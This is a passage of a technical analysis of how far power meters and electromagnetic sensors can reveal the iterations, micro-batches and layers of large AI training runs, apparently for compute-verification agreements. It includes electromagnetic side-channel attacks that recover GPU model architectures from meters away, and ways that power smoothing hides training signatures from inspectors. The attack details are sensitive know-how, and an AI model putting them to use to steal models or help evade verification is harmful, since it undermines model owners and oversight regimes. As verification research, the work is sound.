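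An observer has the best chance of detecting the layer rhythm at the beginning of each iteration. If copies start together and differ in speed by 0.4%, they take about a quarter of a second to drift 1 millisecond apart, which is enough time for about 15 forward passes of a layer. The layer rhythm would remain nearly coherent during that time.

Variation in iteration length also supports using the same window. In Golden and colleagues' 64,000-GPU run, 5% of iterations took less than 17.6 seconds and 5% took more than 21.6. This variation affects all the GPUs alike, so it doesn't weaken their combined signal within an iteration. But if an observer aligns iterations at their starting points and averages them, the later parts will be misaligned, often by more than a second. Meta also reported that Llama 3's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, as midday heat slowed the GPUs.

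#### Copies that meet at every layer

Some training programs synchronize copies of the model more than once per iteration. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and collects the rest of a layer's weights from other GPUs shortly before using them, so the copies also synchronize at every layer. Devraj and colleagues tested this with two tensor groups joined by such exchanges. The median delay in the group without the slowest GPU was still 92–97% of that in the group with it. Llama 3 was trained with a variant that splits the gradients across GPUs but keeps the collected weights after the forward pass, which removes some of these synchronization points.

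Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, tracked the drift through an iteration of fully sharded training on eight AMD GPUs. All eight started together, but the cooler GPUs pulled ahead of the hottest ones over the first few layers. Some of the cooler GPUs then stopped gaining, because they had to wait for weights from the slower GPUs and because communicating while computing slowed them down. At the end of the iteration, the faster GPUs waited for the slowest, and the same pattern repeated in the next iteration.

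That is close to the fixed-delay case, in which spectral lines survive. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) supports the thermal explanation. In its H200 cluster, GPUs at the rear of the servers, near the warm exhaust, stayed hotter than those at the front throughout training, by up to 27%, and slowed down more often.

Devraj and colleagues, however, found no such fixed pattern on Nvidia GPUs. The slowest GPU kept changing from one collective to the next, and a single GPU was last more than half the time in only one workload. In their 128-GPU run, most of the variation was temporary and not tied to a particular GPU or server. Real clusters probably have both kinds of delay, in proportions that depend on the cooling and the chips, so an observer can't assume that fixed delays will preserve the lines.

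### Stragglers

Engineers have collected far more data on stragglers, the slow workers that delay a whole job, than on ordinary timing differences. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs that ByteDance ran on at least 128 GPUs each between January and May 2024. They simulated how long each job would have taken if its slow operations had run as fast as the rest, and compared that with the actual time. Stragglers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time.

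*Greyhound* (2025), a study of a shared cluster with over 10,000 GPUs, found slowdowns that lasted from under a minute to nearly ten hours and made large jobs take 34% longer on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an earlier version of that study, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512–1,024 GPUs. Lin and colleagues note that this figure comes from only 27 jobs.

These figures mostly measure delays caused by the slowest workers, so they don't show that clusters are badly out of step. A job's speed depends on its slowest worker, but its total power depends on all of them. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for large clusters, includes an extreme case in which two of the many hundreds of data-parallel copies in a job on about 4,000 GPUs ran some operations more than 150 times too slowly. Such a fault can delay the whole job, but the other copies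 still run the same layers at the same time until they reach the exchange. If one of 128 copies falls far behind, the rest still produce 127/128 of the coherent swing in power.

Garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory it no longer needs, works in a similar way. Lin and colleagues found that these pauses lasted hundreds of milliseconds and happened at different moments on different workers. At any one time, most copies in a job would be running normally.

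Unequal text lengths are worse for an observer because they affect every copy. The work in attention grows with the square of a sequence's length, so a micro-batch with one long document takes longer than one with the same number of tokens in short documents. Lin and colleagues linked this to slowdowns in 21.4% of jobs, which took 1.34 times as long on average. The differences were largest in jobs trained on very long sequences. Each copy gets new documents in each iteration, so the delays also keep changing.

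The effect is smaller at 8,192 tokens, where by a rough count the work that grows with the square of the sequence length is about 4% of a Llama 3 layer's arithmetic. But if that work made copies differ by only 1% per micro-batch, they would be about 4 milliseconds apart after the first micro-batch, leaving about a third of the 60 Hz component.

### Pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism can weaken the layer signal even when every accelerator keeps perfect time. Suppose 16 stages run identical layers that take 16 milliseconds each, and each stage starts its layers 1 millisecond after the stage before it. At the basic rate of 62.5 Hz, stage 1 is at its peak when stage 9 is at its trough, stage 2 cancels stage 10, and so on. In general, the component at h times the basic rate adds up to

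the sum over k = 0 to 15 of cos(2πh(t/T − k/16))

where T is the layer's duration. This sum is zero unless h is a multiple of 16. The total therefore loses the basic rhythm and the next 14 harmonics, and the first component to survive is the 16th, at 1 kHz.

That component, like other high harmonics, is usually weak to begin with, and it is the most sensitive to timing errors. With a spread of 1 millisecond between copies, the coherent part of the 1 kHz component falls to three billionths of its value with perfect timing. The cancellation at the basic rate mostly survives errors of this size. If each stage's starting time were randomly wrong by 1 millisecond, about 10% of the full 62.5 Hz swing would return.

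Real stages don't have to be evenly spaced. A stage can start as soon as the previous one finishes, so if all layers take equally long and the transfer is instantaneous, the stages change layers at the same moments. Their patterns would then reinforce one another, because the layers they are working on have identical dimensions in Llama 3. In practice, one sequence's results for one layer amount to about 268 megabytes, and sending them over eight 400-gigabit links takes at least 0.7 milliseconds. Sixteen stages, each offset by that much from the one before, would keep about 43% of the basic rhythm.

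Once the pipeline is full, some stages run forward passes while others run backward passes, which take twice as long. This mix makes the layer rhythm harder to follow and weakens slower patterns. In a common schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass of one micro-batch and a backward pass of another. A full cycle lasts three forward-pass times, and each stage runs a third of a cycle behind the one before it, so the variations from any three successive stages cancel. With 16 stages, the variations from 15 cancel and one stage's remain, so the alternation appears in the total signal at a sixteenth of the strength it would have if all stages were in step.

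The layers assigned to a stage also affect the timing. The last stage usually has extra work because it computes the model's predictions and their error. In one job that Lin and colleagues examined, its forward pass took 2.07 times as long as an average stage's, and still took 1.55 times as long as the others' after engineers moved layers to other stages. In 39.3% of the ByteDance jobs, the last stage caused most of the slowdown. The other stages then run at their normal speed and wait for the last one, which makes the spacing uneven but adds pauses at the micro-batch rate.

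The start of an iteration is again the clearest part to measure, because the pipeline fills one group of GPUs at a time and a waiting group draws less power. Meta divided Llama 3 so finely that a micro-batch moved to the next group after a single layer. As the pipeline filled, the cluster's power should have climbed in about 16 steps, roughly 16 milliseconds apart. If a waiting GPU draws 300 W less, each step would be about 0.3 MW, since each group has 1,024 GPUs across the 128 copies of the model. These steps would reveal the number of groups and the duration of a layer, provided the copies start within a few milliseconds of one another. Nobody appears to have looked for them in measurements of a facility's power.

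### Overlapping communication, experts and rare exchanges

Engineers try to make GPUs compute and communicate at the same time so that less time is wasted. Llama 3's training software fetched weights in advance and combined gradients in the background. Lin and colleagues found that communication between copies of the model also overlapped heavily with computing at ByteDance. Overlap shortens the pauses in computing, so the drop in power at the end of an iteration may be shallower and less sharp.

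A layer's own pattern also changes when a GPU computes and communicates at the same time, because the two tasks compete for the GPU's memory and processing units. On Kurzynski and colleagues' AMD server, the amount of overlap differed between GPUs. The hottest GPU was 5–10% slower than the others on operations with the same overlap on every GPU. On one operation with varying overlap, it was 1.5 times as fast as the others, because the cooler GPUs were communicating during it. The timing formula assumes that all devices produce the same pattern with different delays. If the same operation takes longer on some devices than on others, shifting their traces in time would not line them up.

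Mixture-of-experts models depart further from that assumption. Each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs, so a GPU whose experts receive more tokens has more work. When Devraj and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way, the median GPU spent over 60% of its expert-parallel communication time waiting. *GUARD* (2026), a system for finding slow servers, notes that these shifting workloads make imbalance hard to detect even with internal monitoring.

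Mixture-of-experts layers make a model's pattern easier to measure from outside in one way and harder in another. The GPUs in an expert group have to exchange tokens at every expert layer, which limits how far they can drift out of step. But how long each layer takes depends on the text, so the pattern changes between iterations and averaging over them blurs it.

Some training methods avoid frequent exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one in which several learners, each with a copy of the model, train separately for many iterations before combining their progress. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four regions of the United States needed 236 times less network bandwidth than ordinary synchronous training. Learners can run at their own pace between exchanges,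 so their iterations need not coincide. If four equal learners shared one building, the combined swing in power from their iterations would typically be twice that of one learner, rather than the four times it would be if they ran in step. If each building held only one learner, a facility meter would record that learner alone, and its accelerators could still synchronize at every iteration.

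## What power supplies, energy storage and meters let through

Even if all the accelerators were perfectly synchronized, the equipment between the chips and the meter would change the signal. If all 72 GPUs in a rack pause for 1 millisecond and each draws 300 W less during the pause, the rack's chips draw 21.6 kW less for that millisecond. Most stages of the power path store a little energy, so they can keep drawing a steady current for a while after downstream demand changes.

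### Following a dip outward

The dip first reaches the voltage regulators and capacitors on each GPU's board. Jensen and colleagues write that such circuits smooth processor events shorter than 1 millisecond, but Maia and colleagues could still detect brief dips between operations in measurements of the cable that feeds the board. A 1-millisecond dip probably reaches that cable at close to its full depth, with rounded edges.

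The server's power supply converts alternating current from the mains into direct current at about 50 volts. The current it draws has to follow the smooth wave of the mains voltage, so the control loop that sets the size of this current reacts slowly, and capacitors cover the difference between the power drawn and the power the server uses. If the supply acts as the simple filter described below, the dip on the mains side still involves about 22 joules, but it is only about 0.9 kW deep and takes about 23 milliseconds to fade to a third of that depth. The forward pass of a Llama 3 layer takes only about 16 milliseconds, so dips from successive layers overlap.

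Some racks also contain a battery or large capacitors, which charge when the chips draw less power and discharge when they draw more. With enough storage and fast enough control, a dip in the chips' power draw barely changes how much power the rack draws.

A UPS usually smooths slow power swings much less. In its normal mode, the common type converts mains power to direct current and back, with a battery connected in between for outages. In its energy-saving mode, power bypasses the converters. Jensen and colleagues note that operators cannot count on a conventional UPS to smooth swings that last for seconds, because it is designed for grid faults. Many training sites have no UPS for their computers, since a run can resume from its last checkpoint after an outage, which makes the cost hard to justify.

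The transformer changes the voltage but stores very little energy, so slow swings in power pass through it almost unchanged. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that a synchronized step in a training job's power reaches the distribution units, the substation and the grid connection. The paper offers no measurements of its own, but Dominion's record of a 0.40 Hz computing cycle on the grid is consistent with this account.

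### Where the 50-millisecond limit comes from

The server power supply is the critical stage for detecting a model's layers. A GPU's power can jump within microseconds, but the supply's input current stays at its old level for one to two mains cycles before it rises, according to *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of power engineers. The whole ramp therefore takes up to about 50 milliseconds.

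This figure has less support than its repetition suggests. Cheerla also says that facility ramps are limited to roughly 50 milliseconds, but he cites Meier and colleagues, who credit a 2025 work by Li and Li. Meier and colleagues explain the mechanism but don't show a measured ramp. Elsewhere they write that a single machine's failure can drop 30–50% of a training site's active load "within microseconds". If the 50-millisecond limit is right, a drop that fast can only describe the load on the chips' side of the power supplies.

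Two other published figures are close to 50 milliseconds but measure different things. According to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Nvidia's data-center GPUs may exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and designers normally expect the rack's power supplies to hide these peaks. Jensen and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 racks have capacitors for transients of up to 60 milliseconds. Both figures suggest that power supplies can store enough energy to cover a gap of this length, but they don't show how much of a continuous 10 Hz or 60 Hz fluctuation gets through.

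#### A first estimate of the bandwidth

The simplest model of the power supply is a first-order filter, whose output moves toward its input at a speed proportional to the gap between them. After a sudden step, such a filter takes 0.35/f_c seconds to go from 10% to 90% of the way, where f_c is its cutoff frequency. A rise time of 0.05 seconds therefore implies a cutoff of 0.35/0.05, or 7 Hz. The filter passes a fluctuation of frequency f with this fraction of its amplitude:

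1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

A 1 Hz iteration cycle keeps 99% of its amplitude, and an 11 Hz micro-batch rhythm keeps 54%. Llama 3's layer rhythm keeps 23% in the backward pass, where it runs at about 30 Hz, and 12% in the forward pass, where it runs at about 60 Hz. In the 80-layer example, the layer rhythm runs at 1.4 kHz or above and keeps 0.5% or less.

A signal could still be large with only 12% of it getting through. If the power draw of each of Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs varied by 100 W with every layer, in perfect step, the total variation would be 1.6 MW at the chips and about 190 kW on the mains side. An observer who knew the filter's response could also correct for it by dividing each frequency component by the fraction that passed. This magnifies noise along with the signal, but averaging over many iterations can reduce the noise. This method cannot undo the cancellation between copies of a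 model that are out of step. For layers as slow as Llama 3's, timing differences are probably a bigger obstacle than the power supply.

#### Where the simple model fails

Meier and colleagues describe a supply that holds its current for one to two grid cycles and then raises it, whereas a first-order filter starts to respond immediately. On a 60 Hz grid, the hold lasts 17–33 milliseconds, which leaves 17–33 of the 50 milliseconds for the rise. If the hold only delays a repeating pattern without weakening it, and the rise alone acts as a filter, the cutoff is between about 10 and 21 Hz. A 60 Hz component then keeps 17–33% of its amplitude instead of 12%.

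That assumes every supply responds after the same delay. If a supply's response depends on the mains cycle, its delay might vary with when the change arrives and which of the three mains phases feeds it. If the delay varied between supplies with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, only about 17% of a 60 Hz component would remain in the sum, before any filtering. The published description is too brief to tell which case is closer to the truth.

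A first-order filter also weakens every frequency above its cutoff and never amplifies any, whereas real supplies contain feedback loops that can oscillate and so may strengthen fluctuations near certain frequencies. At an American site, a layer rhythm at 60 Hz would be harder to identify because small imperfections in the mains current produce power fluctuations at exactly that frequency.

#### Direct-current racks

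New designs convert alternating current to direct current farther from the chips. Meier and colleagues describe one in which a cabinet beside the computing rack converts mains power to 400 volts of direct current. Nvidia has proposed converting the incoming supply to 800 volts of direct current at the edge of the building and distributing it to the racks, where smaller converters reduce it to 54 or 12 volts.

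The direct-current lines between the chips and the converter at the edge of the building would have no mains cycle to delay the signal, so a sensor on one of them might pick up faster changes than a sensor at the mains input of a present-day rack. The delay would move to the building's edge, where it would still affect a meter at the grid connection.

Capacitors could take away this advantage. The GB300's capacitors can cover 60 milliseconds, which is nearly four forward passes of a Llama 3 layer and about two-thirds of a micro-batch in the 80-layer example. How much of a layer's pattern reaches the sensor would depend on the capacitors' size and which side of them the sensor is on.

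### What a meter averages away

If the meter averages its readings, it weakens fast fluctuations further. Averaging over a window of w seconds multiplies the amplitude of a fluctuation at frequency f by |sin(πfw) / (πfw)|, as in the simulations of training detection.

The table applies the formula to four instruments, using illustrative windows of 15 minutes for a utility meter, 0.1 seconds for a treaty meter that takes ten readings a second, two mains cycles for a grid recorder that takes 60 readings a second, and 0.0001 seconds for a fast rack sensor.

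| Instrument | Window | Iteration (1 Hz) | Micro-batch (11 Hz) | Llama 3 layer (60 Hz) | Layer in the 80-layer example (1.4 kHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | 15 minutes | less than 0.04% | less than 0.004% | less than 0.001% | practically 0 |
| Treaty meter | 100 ms | 98% | 9% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Grid recorder | 33 ms | nearly 100% | 79% | 0 | less than 1% |
| Fast rack sensor | 0.1 ms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

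An observer can learn almost nothing from an ordinary utility meter. Bashir and colleagues explain that utilities designed these meters to record cumulative use at a coarse resolution because the combined demand of many unrelated customers changes slowly. A bill or a 15-minute load profile can show that a site is busy but not how long its iterations last. The treaty meter expected by Kimpson and colleagues is fast enough to detect training but removes most of the micro-batch rhythm.

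The zeros at 60 Hz occur only because both windows contain a whole number of cycles. A layer rhythm at 50 Hz would keep about 17% of its amplitude in the grid recorder. But 60 readings a second are too few to capture a 50 Hz fluctuation correctly, so it would appear in the record at 10 Hz, where an observer could easily mistake it for micro-batches.

Grid recorders are likely to get faster for reasons unrelated to AI verification. Cheerla reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation considers 30 or 60 frames a second too slow for the faster oscillations of large loads, and says that 120 or 240 would improve accuracy. The grid operator Southwest Power Pool plans to require higher-resolution recorders. Meier and colleagues recommend putting such recorders inside data centers as well as at the grid connection. Recorders inside a data center could capture more about a training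 run than a treaty meter would, although the utility would want them only to catch dangerous oscillations.

### Power smoothing

Operators of large training clusters have strong reasons to flatten their power draw. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and repeated swings can cause resonance and stress equipment. Any method that protects the grid from these swings also reduces the information in meter readings, by an amount that depends on where the smoothing happens.

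#### Extra work and power floors

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares three methods. The first is software that gives a GPU extra work when its real work pauses. The engineers' program, Firefly, monitors each GPU's activity and runs matrix multiplications when activity drops. Firefly could raise power draw to the GPU's full rated power, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But it wasted energy, and it took up many processor cores because it had to process activity readings every millisecond. The GPU's more reliable counters update only every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to detect a 20 Hz swing.

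The second method is built into Nvidia's GB200. An operator sets how fast the GPU's power may rise and fall, the minimum power (the floor) it draws while a job is running, and how long it stays at that floor after work stops. The engineers tested a floor of 65% of rated power on real hardware with an artificial on-off load. They tested a 90% floor only in simulation, using the power trace of a real training job, and it raised energy use by 10.5%.

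Even with the floor at its highest setting, 90% of rated power, a GPU's power draw can still swing by 20% of its rating, because the limit on short peaks can't go below 110%. The engineers give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, a limit this feature alone couldn't meet.

In principle, a floor could also hide iterations better than it hides layers. For example, a GPU rated at 1,000 W might have a floor of 900 W. If its power would otherwise drop to 300 W while it waits for gradients, the floor holds it at 900 W and removes most of the power swing in each iteration. If its power alternates between 1,000 W and 920 W during different parts of a layer, it stays above the floor and the variation passes unchanged. This follows from how a floor works, but the published tests don't examine it.

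*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software smoother that can draw up to 800 W per GPU, and reports that it "completely mitigated" the power pulses from training on a cluster spanning a whole region. This is good evidence that software can suppress the large power swing in each training iteration at full scale, but weaker evidence that it removes small fluctuations. Fluctuations of 1% would be hard to see in a plot of the cluster's total power, even though at 100 MW they would amount to 1 MW.

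#### Storage in the rack

The third method, storage, can shift energy from the pauses to the busy periods instead of wasting it. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* recommends putting storage in the rack and combining it with one of the other methods, because storage alone would need a very large battery to handle a long ramp at the start or end of a job. The paper only simulates the storage, but Jensen and colleagues have since built and tested a 10 kW prototype of their own design, EasyRider.

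EasyRider has two filters. Inductors and capacitors weaken fluctuations above about 4 Hz without any active control. For slower changes, sensors measure the rack's power and a battery supplies or absorbs the difference, so that the draw from the grid approaches its new level gradually. The battery part behaves as a first-order filter with a cutoff of

f_b = β / 2π

where β is the fastest change allowed, as a fraction of rated power per second. For the prototype, β was 0.1, which gives a cutoff of about 0.016 Hz.

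Jensen and colleagues fed the prototype a power profile based on the trace from Microsoft's paper. The rack's power fell by 80% within milliseconds, but the draw on the grid side never changed by more than 10% of rated power per second. Every frequency component above 2 Hz stayed below their limit of one ten-thousandth of the normalized magnitude. In a separate test on an old server with two GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than software that ran extra work. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500. At the same price per watt, the equipment for a GB200 rack would add less than 1.25% to the rack's cost, so cost is unlikely to deter operators.

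Very slow power cycles get through more easily. By the battery formula, a 1 Hz iteration cycle keeps about 1.6% of its amplitude, while Llama 3's cycle of about 0.16 Hz keeps 10%. Golden and colleagues describe a run on more than 64,000 GPUs with iterations of about 19 seconds, and its cycle would keep nearly 30%. Storage of this kind could therefore hide micro-batches and layers almost completely but leave the iteration rate of the largest runs detectable.

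The surviving 1.6% of a faster cycle might be detectable too. If every rack has the same filter, each computing job's signal keeps its strength relative to the others. But it weakens relative to the signal from cooling equipment and the meter's own noise, which don't pass through the filter.

#### Both sides of the battery

Storage smooths only the power that flows between it and the grid. If a rack repeatedly draws 100 kW for 0.7 seconds and then 30 kW for 0.3 seconds, its average draw is 79 kW. An ideal battery would discharge at 21 kW during the busy part and charge at 49 kW during the pause, releasing and then storing 14.7 kilojoules in each cycle. A meter on the grid side of the battery would read a constant 79 kW. A meter between the battery and the chips would still alternate between 100 kW and 30 kW, because the chips' demand hasn't changed. A meter on the battery's own cable would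 record the same 70 kW swing, inverted.

Jensen and colleagues' test traces show the same division, with a jagged line for the rack and a smooth one for the grid. A battery at the site's substation would leave the swings intact throughout the building, but extra work and power floors change the GPU's own power draw, so they weaken the iteration cycle at every measurement point.

An agreement that relied on power meters would have to specify which side of the rack storage they go on. If inspectors put their meter on the grid side, the host could hide the iteration cycle with equipment it has good reasons to install. If they put it on the chip side, they would still see the cycle, but they would also have access to any faster detail, which the host would object to.

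### How much the grid rules require operators to remove

Grid rules limit how much a site's power can swing, so its operator can leave smaller swings in place. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine grid operators. Alberta's operator limits changes in load to 10 MW per minute, and Denmark's to 60 MW per minute. In a 1 Hz cycle, power rises for only half a second at a time, so a strict reading of Alberta's limit would allow a swing of just 83 kW and rule out the 2.1 MW swing of the 10,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example. But a grid operator that checks only how average power changes from one minute to the next would not detect that swing.

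Southern Company's rule limits oscillations directly. Cheerla reports that the limit for each 0.1 Hz slice of the spectrum is 10 MW below 5 Hz and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. At 210 W per accelerator, a cluster would need roughly 48,000 accelerators in step before its iteration swing reached 10 MW. The layer rhythm estimated for Llama 3, 190 kW at about 60 Hz, is far below the 2.5 MW limit and just outside the regulated band. The rule therefore gives operators of the largest clusters a reason to suppress the iteration swing, but no operator a reason to suppress the layer rhythm. That rhythm would disappear mainly as a side effect, when an operator chose storage to smooth the slower swings.

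### Rhythms that the equipment creates

The power path can also add its own patterns, some at the frequencies where an observer would look for micro-batches. Cheerla describes a Meta facility in which interactions between the power supplies and the building's electrical network produced components at 49 and 71 Hz, which are 11 Hz below and above the 60 Hz mains frequency. A mains current has this pair in its spectrum when its amplitude rises and falls 11 times a second. A power meter would therefore record an oscillation at 11 Hz, the same rate at which micro-batches repeat in the 80-layer example.

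The 14.7 Hz oscillation in Dominion's area began in a similar range. Cheerla reports that engineers tracked a 10–11 Hz disturbance as its damping decreased, until it became a steady oscillation that lasted about two hours. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units caused the oscillation. Someone with only the power record could have mistaken the change in frequency for a change in the training schedule.

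Meier and colleagues describe a test that shows how closely such an oscillation can follow the computing load. An operator ran all the servers at one site at full load and then idled them together. At high load, the site's 40 UPS units began to oscillate, and disconnecting one pair from the supply stopped it. The load at which the oscillation began depended on the electrical properties of the feed. In one case it started when the utility took a transformer out of service, although the computing had not changed. The operator eventually stopped the problem by making the units' control loops less sensitive. The same operator found a much faster oscillation in server power supplies, at 9 to 11 times the mains frequency. On a 60 Hz grid that is 540–660 Hz, a range in which an observer might look for signs of the parts of a layer.

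Because these oscillations can depend on load, they could appear during the arithmetic in each iteration and stop during communication. Averaging many iterations would then strengthen the false pattern along with any real one. Smoothing software could create a similar false pattern, because a program such as Firefly has to stop its extra work at intervals to check whether the real work has resumed.

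Changing the workload would help to distinguish a micro-batch rhythm from an oscillation caused by the equipment. If the operator split the same data into 16 micro-batches instead of 8, a micro-batch rhythm would roughly double in frequency, from 11 to 22 Hz. An oscillation caused by the equipment would stay near 11 Hz, or shift by an amount unrelated to the new schedule. An observer without the host's cooperation would have to wait for such a change and would not know what had changed.

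### What plausibly survives at each point

The table combines the measurements with the estimates above. The percentages cover only the power path and are calculated with the 7 Hz filter for power supplies and the battery formula for storage. The meter's averaging and timing differences between accelerators would reduce them further.

| Measurement point | Iterations (0.05–1 Hz) | Micro-batches (about 11 Hz) | Slow layers (30–60 Hz) | Fast layers and parts of layers (300 Hz and above) |
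|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board cable of one GPU | survive (estimated) | survive (estimated) | survive (estimated) | survive (measured by Maia and colleagues) |
| Direct-current line between the chips and any storage | survive (estimated) | probably survive (estimated) | depend on the capacitors (estimated) | uncertain |
| Mains input of a rack without storage | survive (measured on DGX-H100 racks) | 54% (estimated) | 12–23% (estimated) | 2% or less (estimated) |
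| Grid side of storage like EasyRider | 30% at 0.05 Hz, 1.6% at 1 Hz (estimated) | almost nothing (measured on a 10 kW prototype) | almost nothing (estimated) | practically nothing (estimated) |
| Grid connection of a site without smoothing | a 0.40 Hz computing cycle survives (measured by Dominion) | 54% (estimated) | 12–23% (estimated) | 2% or less (estimated) |
| 15-minute utility meter | lost (estimated) | lost (estimated) | lost (estimated) | lost (estimated) |

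## Whether electromagnetic measurements avoid those limits

Power meters fail to show a model's layers mainly because power supplies smooth out fast changes and because the total power reading combines copies of the model that have drifted out of step. An electromagnetic sensor could avoid both problems. Currents in the chips, boards and direct-current cables produce fields before the power supply smooths out the fast changes. A sensor next to one rack picks up that rack more strongly than the rest of the cluster. In Llama 3's cluster, such a sensor would mostly have measured two closely synchronized tensor groups.

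### How fields weaken with distance

A long straight conductor carrying a current I produces a magnetic field at distance r of

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

where μ₀ is a physical constant. Doubling the distance halves the field. But current has to return to its source, and designers usually run the return conductor beside the supply. Two opposite currents a small distance d apart nearly cancel, which leaves

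B ≈ μ₀Id / (2πr²)

so doubling the distance cuts the field to a quarter.

If the 72 GPUs in a rack drew power from a 50-volt supply bar, and each GPU's draw varied by 100 W with every layer, in step with the others, the current in the bar would vary by 144 amperes. By the first formula, the field from a single bar would vary by about 290 microtesla at 10 centimeters and 29 at 1 meter. A return bar 2 centimeters away would reduce these variations to about 58 and 0.6 microtesla. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect even 0.6 microtesla, but nearby mains cables also produce fields at 50 or 60 Hz, the rate at which Llama 3's layers repeat.

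An antenna works differently. The radio field from a distant transmitter is

E = √(30PG) / r

where P is the radiated power in watts and G describes how strongly the source favors the antenna's direction. It weakens only as 1/r, so it reaches much farther than the magnetic field of a paired cable. A layer rhythm of 60 Hz can't travel this way by itself, because its wavelength is 5,000 kilometers and a rack is far too small to radiate it. It can travel on a faster signal. A GPU's memory clock radiates at gigahertz frequencies, and the strength of that signal rises and falls with memory traffic, much as an AM radio station's signal follows the sound.

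*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) gives a common rule that the far field begins at a distance of 2D²/λ from a source, where D is the source's size and λ is the wavelength. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimeters, so the far field of a 30-centimeter graphics card begins 3 meters away, while that of a 2-meter rack radiating as a single source would begin about 130 meters away. An antenna in the same room would therefore not receive the rack's emissions as if from a single point, and moving it would change which GPUs it picked up best.

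### One rack in a row

Consider a row of 21 identical racks, 60 centimeters apart, with a sensor in front of the middle one. The other racks run unrelated jobs, so their signals add incoherently. If r_k is the distance from the sensor to rack k and the field weakens as 1/rⁿ, the neighbors' typical combined signal, as a fraction of the target's, is

√(the sum over the 20 neighbors of (r/r_k)²ⁿ)

When the sensor is 60 centimeters from the target, for example, it is 85 centimeters from the nearest neighbor. Under the 1/r² law, the neighbor contributes half as much as the target.

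| Distance from the target rack | Neighbors' signal if fields fall as 1/r² | Neighbors' signal if fields fall as 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4% of the target's | 29% of the target's |
| 60 cm | 78% | 140% |
| 1 m | 127% | 193% |
| 3 m | 256% | 320% |

These values are calculated by treating each rack as a single source. The neighbors' signal becomes as strong as the target's at about 75 centimeters under the 1/r² law and about 40 centimeters under the 1/r law. A sensor fixed to the rack door would mostly measure one rack, while one across the aisle would measure a mixture of racks.

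An observer could improve on these figures with a directional antenna. A panel 20 centimeters wide has a beam roughly 17 degrees across at 5 GHz, which covers about one rack's width at 2 meters. But metal racks and walls reflect radio waves, so signals from neighboring racks would still reach the antenna indirectly. Averaging many iterations of the target's job would also help, as it does with a power trace.

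Neighboring racks interfere less if the whole row works on one training run. Racks in step with the target strengthen its pattern, but racks holding other copies of the model would make the layers harder to distinguish, as they do in a measurement of total power. Neighboring racks affect the measurement less when the sensor is closer to its target.

### Attacks from across a room

Researchers have read the layers of a neural network from several meters away, but only on one GPU at a time. For *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues placed an antenna 2 meters from a computer with an RTX 2080, a consumer Nvidia graphics card. They tuned the antenna to 1,700 MHz, one eighth of the card's memory data rate, and repeated the measurement through a 16-centimeter drywall partition.

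Graphics cards are designed to vary their clock frequency to spread their emissions over a wider band, which hides the layer pattern in noise. Liang and colleagues used a card of the same kind to work out the repeating pattern of this variation and undid its effect. They could then identify the convolutional and dense layers of two well-known image networks by eye, with or without the wall. They gave no accuracy rate. Short steps, such as activation functions and pooling, were hard to tell apart, and the layers became indistinct when the images and batches were small.

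Liang and colleagues also estimated a layer's dimensions from its duration. For one input size, a convolution with 32 filters lasted about 14,200 readings on average and one with 64 lasted about 27,500, so the two were easy to distinguish. Other combinations of filter size, stride and filter number took nearly the same time. For those, they proposed recording several runs and choosing the most likely match.

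*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer attack, ModelSpy, that automates the analysis, and reports error rates for it. The researchers used a 5 GHz antenna and a radio receiver small enough to fit in a backpack. They tested the attack on five consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti, running 260 architectures that the classifier hadn't seen in training.

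Collecting the training data is normally laborious because someone has to match each stretch of radio signal to the layer that produced it. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the signal follows the GPU's memory traffic, which profiling software can record and label automatically. They trained the classifier first on memory records from 2,300 architectures and then on radio signals from another 260. This raised its accuracy at labeling readings to 97.6%, from 92.5% when trained on radio signals alone.

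That 97.6% applies at the default distance of 1 meter. Estimates of layer dimensions were 94.0% accurate in the same tests. The table gives results for one card, the RTX 3060 Ti.

| Condition | Readings labeled correctly | Dimensions estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | about 87% | 82% |
| 7 m | 42% | not stated |
| Behind a concrete wall | over 90% | 86% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m away | 88% | 81% |

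Xiao and colleagues report a working range of 6 meters, and a first trial with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 meters. The high percentages count individual readings, so they overstate how well the attack recovers a whole network. The recovered sequence of layers needed corrections equal to 14% of its length on average, and 20% for ResNet-101. The classifier labeled only about 70% of readings correctly when it was trained on one generation of cards and tested on another.

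Horvath and colleagues have since detected leakage from 1 meter away, through glass, from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a more powerful consumer card. They call this part of their work exploratory.

#### From one card to a populated rack

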